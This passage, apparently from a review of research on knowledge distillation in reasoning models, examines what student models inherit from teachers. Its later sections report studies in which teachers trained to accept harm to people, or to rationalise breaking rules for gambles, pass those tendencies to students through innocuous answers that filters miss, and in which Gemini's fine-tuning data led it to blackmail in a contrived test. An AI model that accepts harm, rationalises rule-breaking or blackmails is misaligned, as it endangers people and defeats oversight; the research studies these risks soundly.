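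The results support the first part of the claim, since the students wrote planning sentences on unfamiliar problems that they would seldom have written before distillation. Liu and colleagues sorted sentences into those that carry out a step, those that check or question earlier work, and those that change direction. Student-originated sentences already included checks and changes of direction, and boosted sentences included more of them. The students therefore already had these habits, and distillation made them more frequent.

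After about 4,000 tokens, nearly everything DeepSeek's 7B student wrote counted as teacher-originated. The original student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could handle only about 4,000 tokens of text, and beyond that length it would give a low probability to almost any sentence, even a routine multiplication. The change therefore shows that the student learned to keep going for longer, but it is weak evidence of which reasoning patterns the student learned.

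Provenance tracing also provides limited evidence for the second part of the claim. In science answers, many sentences traced to the teacher contained relevant knowledge, often at points where the reasoning had stalled. As with prefix recovery, the method can't show whether the original student lacked such a fact or had stored it but seldom recalled it.

Liu and colleagues also used the labels to choose training data. For each question, they picked the teacher's answer with the most sentences that the teacher rated much more probable than the student did. Across four pairs of teacher and student, this raised average mathematics scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over picking an answer at random. A rival method, which picks the answer closest to what the student would write, did about as well as random choice. This result counts against the idea that familiar text is always the best training material,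 which Chandra and colleagues' paraphrasing results had seemed to favour. When Liu and colleagues selected answers to science questions in the same way, the student's score on a set of olympiad problems, mostly in mathematics, rose from 44.0% to 48.0%, so what the student learned from these sentences was not tied to one subject. However, answers with many such sentences tend to be long, and length may explain part of the advantage.

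### Counting reasoning behaviours

A simpler approach is to count words and behaviours in the student's answers. Hu, Lu and colleagues improved a student by training it on fewer than 920 examples, then compared its text with that of the base model and of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The distilled student used far more logical connectors and more "anthropomorphic tokens", words that make the text sound like a person thinking. It also more often tried a problem from several angles and kept track of its own progress, a behaviour they call metacognitive awareness.

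The study fits the first part of the claim, but it is less clear whether the behaviours caused the improvement. Hu, Lu and colleagues call the resulting flexibility "essential for solving reasoning problems". *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, says more cautiously that the behaviours "appear to be key factors". This caution is justified because students trained on shuffled or incomplete traces also wrote many more of these words but solved fewer problems.

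### Long reasoning in a student's parameters

If long reasoning is partly a style, a student might store that style separately from its ability to solve problems. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for this style in the weights of very small students (0.5 to 1 billion parameters).

They needed teachers that differed in how much they reasoned and in little else. They made them by mixing the weights of two related models, one that writes long traces and one that answers briefly:

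teacher = (1 − λ) × long-reasoning model + λ × short-answer model

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher's traces get shorter, and it almost abruptly stops writing a block of thinking before its answers. In one pair of models, the share of answers with such a block fell by 90 percentage points between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4. For each pair, Kim, Jung and colleagues trained students only on problems that the teacher had solved at every value of λ, so the problems stayed the same and only the style of the solutions changed.

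The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which limits the change in each layer to a few directions, here 16. Students whose teachers still reasoned at length shared 5 to 8 of these directions. Once the teacher stopped thinking, its students' changes mostly fell outside those shared directions. The researchers then removed the shared directions from students that had trained on the longest traces. The table gives averages over nine teacher-student combinations on MATH problems.

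| Student | Words such as "wait" per 1,000 | Tokens per answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |
| Trained on long traces | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| The same, common directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |
| Trained on short answers | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3 |

Removing a few directions almost eliminated the long-reasoning style and restored most of the accuracy that the students had lost in training. Cutting the students' long answers to the same length left only 16.0% correct, so shorter answers alone don't explain the recovery. Removing the directions also eliminated the style on school mathematics and graduate-level science questions, although the researchers had found the directions using competition mathematics.

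In the opposite test, Kim, Jung and colleagues added the directions at double strength to students trained on short answers. The students began to write words like "wait" early on but hardly ever finished an answer. With two of the three pairs of teacher models, only 0.1% of answers were finished, compared with 83% and 89% without the added directions.

The evidence that this style occupies its own part of the training change is also weaker than it looks in the table. Removing the common directions left 3–4% of the reflective words. Removing equally large random parts of the change left 29%, 4% and 24% in the three pairs of models, so in the second pair the choice of directions hardly mattered. In two pairs, removing the common directions returned the students almost to their untrained state, so those directions may contain most of what the students had learned.

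The larger limitation is that these students scored below their untrained versions in 41 of 54 comparisons, as Li, Yue and colleagues' work on small students would suggest. The experiment shows that a student can pick up the form of long reasoning and still get worse, but we can't learn from it where a larger student stores reasoning that helps. Unlike the experiment with random tables and bracketed expressions, it also doesn't compare skills with facts.

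### Effort and difficulty

People take longer over harder problems, and some reasoning models write longer traces for them. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether distillation passes this pattern on to the student model. The title uses two Chinese idioms, one about someone who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally, and the other about a student who surpasses the teacher.

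One paper used human response times from an earlier study of arithmetic, syllogisms, formal logic, comparisons between people, and everyday causal reasoning. It gave the same problems to DeepSeek-R1, six of its students, and instruction-tuned models from the same families as the students, then correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people had taken. A correlation of 1 would mean that, on a logarithmic scale, a model's reasoning length rises exactly in step with people's response times.

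| Models | Correlation with human times | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2 |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0 |
| Six comparison models | 0.53 | 85.7 |

The students solved more problems than the comparison models, but the length of their reasoning matched how hard people find the problems less closely. Hu, Peng and colleagues argue that the students copied their teacher's wordiness but not its ability to reason longer on problems that need it. They attribute this to the training method. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded for a long trace only if it leads to the right answer, while a student in supervised fine-tuning is trained to reproduce every token of the trace, useful or not.

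As further evidence, the paper reports that distillation multiplies the number of tokens per correct answer by about 2.44, and concludes that students lengthen their answers by a fixed factor regardless of difficulty. This doesn't follow, because the paper estimated the factor from averages for six pairs of models, which don't show how a student treats easy and hard problems. A fixed factor would also have left the correlation at 0.53, since it would raise the logarithm of every trace's length by the same amount. The correlation fell to 0.34, so the students must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in a way that did not match human difficulty.

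Some of the fall may come from the comparison itself. The researchers counted only the tokens inside the thinking block for the students, but the whole answer for the comparison models. The comparison models were also not always the students' starting points, since DeepSeek built its 7B student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not on the instruction-tuned version used here.

A student that matches human effort poorly may still reason well. The most accurate student, with 70 billion parameters, got 96.4% of the problems right. Yet it matched people least of all the students on a related measure that compares relative effort within each task, with a correlation of 0.06. It may have spent many tokens checking easy arithmetic, which wastes computation but doesn't harm the answer. The study is reasonable evidence that students don't fully learn their teacher's way of allocating effort. That would limit the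 first part of the claim, because a useful habit of checking includes knowing when to check.

### Ordinary answers that change other behaviour

Teachers can also pass on tendencies that are never stated in their answers. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between accepting and avoiding harm to people. One version learned to accept the harm and the other to avoid it. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered the same science, mathematics and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, and the resulting training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

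They trained students from three other model families or generations on these answers, then tested them on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided the harm.

| Version of the teacher | Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
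| Harm-avoiding | 56.3 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
| Unmodified | 50.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| Harm-accepting | 24.9 | 31.0 | 28.1 |

Each student moved towards its own teacher's tendency, although all of them had trained on correct answers to the same questions. The third student, Ministral-8B, followed the same order. Granite showed the effect even though IBM makes that model and Alibaba makes the teacher, so the effect does not require a shared starting point. The students' scores on new science questions were nearly the same whichever of the two altered teachers they had.

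The shift was fairly specific to how the students weighed a goal against harm to others, which was also what Tang and Yen had changed in the teachers. Students of different teachers showed no consistent difference on two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of a Mistral model as teachers, and the Granite student then showed little difference.

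A small number of word choices carry part of the signal. Tang and Yen gave both altered teachers the same preceding text at each position in an answer and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. These tokens differed at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how", "rather" or "outcome". Leaving those positions out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reliably reduce the gaps. Accuracy on science questions hardly changed in either case.

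A token like "how" in a chemistry answer is neither a fact nor a step of reasoning, but a change that makes many such small choices more probable can evidently affect decisions elsewhere. The difference survived when another model paraphrased all the answers before training, so exact wording doesn't fully explain it. It also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the teacher wrote none of the text. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 28.4% and 33.4% of cases, compared with 35.8% and 42.5% for those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher.

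Tang and Yen later trained some of the students to prefer safer answers. This raised harm avoidance from 31.0% to 39.3% in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher and from 45.6% to 52.1% in the student of the unmodified teacher, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 14.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

### Motivated reasoning and other inherited habits

Students can inherit reasoning patterns such as motivated reasoning, in which a model settles on a conclusion it favours and then finds arguments for it. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles, which sometimes rationalised breaking a rule to take one. Three student models fine-tuned on its reasoning and answers, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, also became motivated reasoners.

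For the main comparison, Koghuashvili trained six copies of the original Qwen3.5-9B, three on answers from the altered teacher and three on answers from an unaltered one. The training questions were dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, dilemmas in which a rule required the safe choice, or a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. A student could learn to rationalise even from the dilemmas in which either choice was allowed. The training data resembled the test more closely than in Tang and Yen's experiment, because even those dilemmas were about gambles and the answers showed how the teacher argued for them.

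Rationalising is a reusable way of proceeding by the definition in the first part of the claim, so this result supports the idea that distillation transfers reasoning patterns. It also means a transferred pattern can make a student's reasoning worse. A filter that checks only final answers would not catch such a pattern when every permitted answer counts as correct.

Both experiments used artificially altered teachers, but *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes something similar in Google's Gemini. The paper studies a version that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning and that sometimes confused the current date or resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both behaviours came largely from the model that had written the training answers. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the behaviours, but deleting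 the same prompts from the training data did not, apparently because the remaining answers were enough to pass the behaviours on. A third trait, a tendency to express negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

Not every trait passes from teacher to student. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. By their measure, the teacher's answers were 45 points more censored on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched questions about other subjects. The students improved at financial reasoning and showed no more censorship than their base model. All three researchers work for CTGT, which released one of these students and so has an interest in showing that such models are safe to use.

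In the same study, a student trained on its own answers reached the same financial score as one trained on DeepSeek's. The gain therefore didn't depend on anything specific to DeepSeek, and a student that learns so little from its teacher may have little opportunity to pick up the teacher's other habits. DeepSeek's censorship was also tied to certain subjects, and financial questions may rarely have triggered it. Tang and Yen's teachers had a more general tendency that affected word choices even in science answers.
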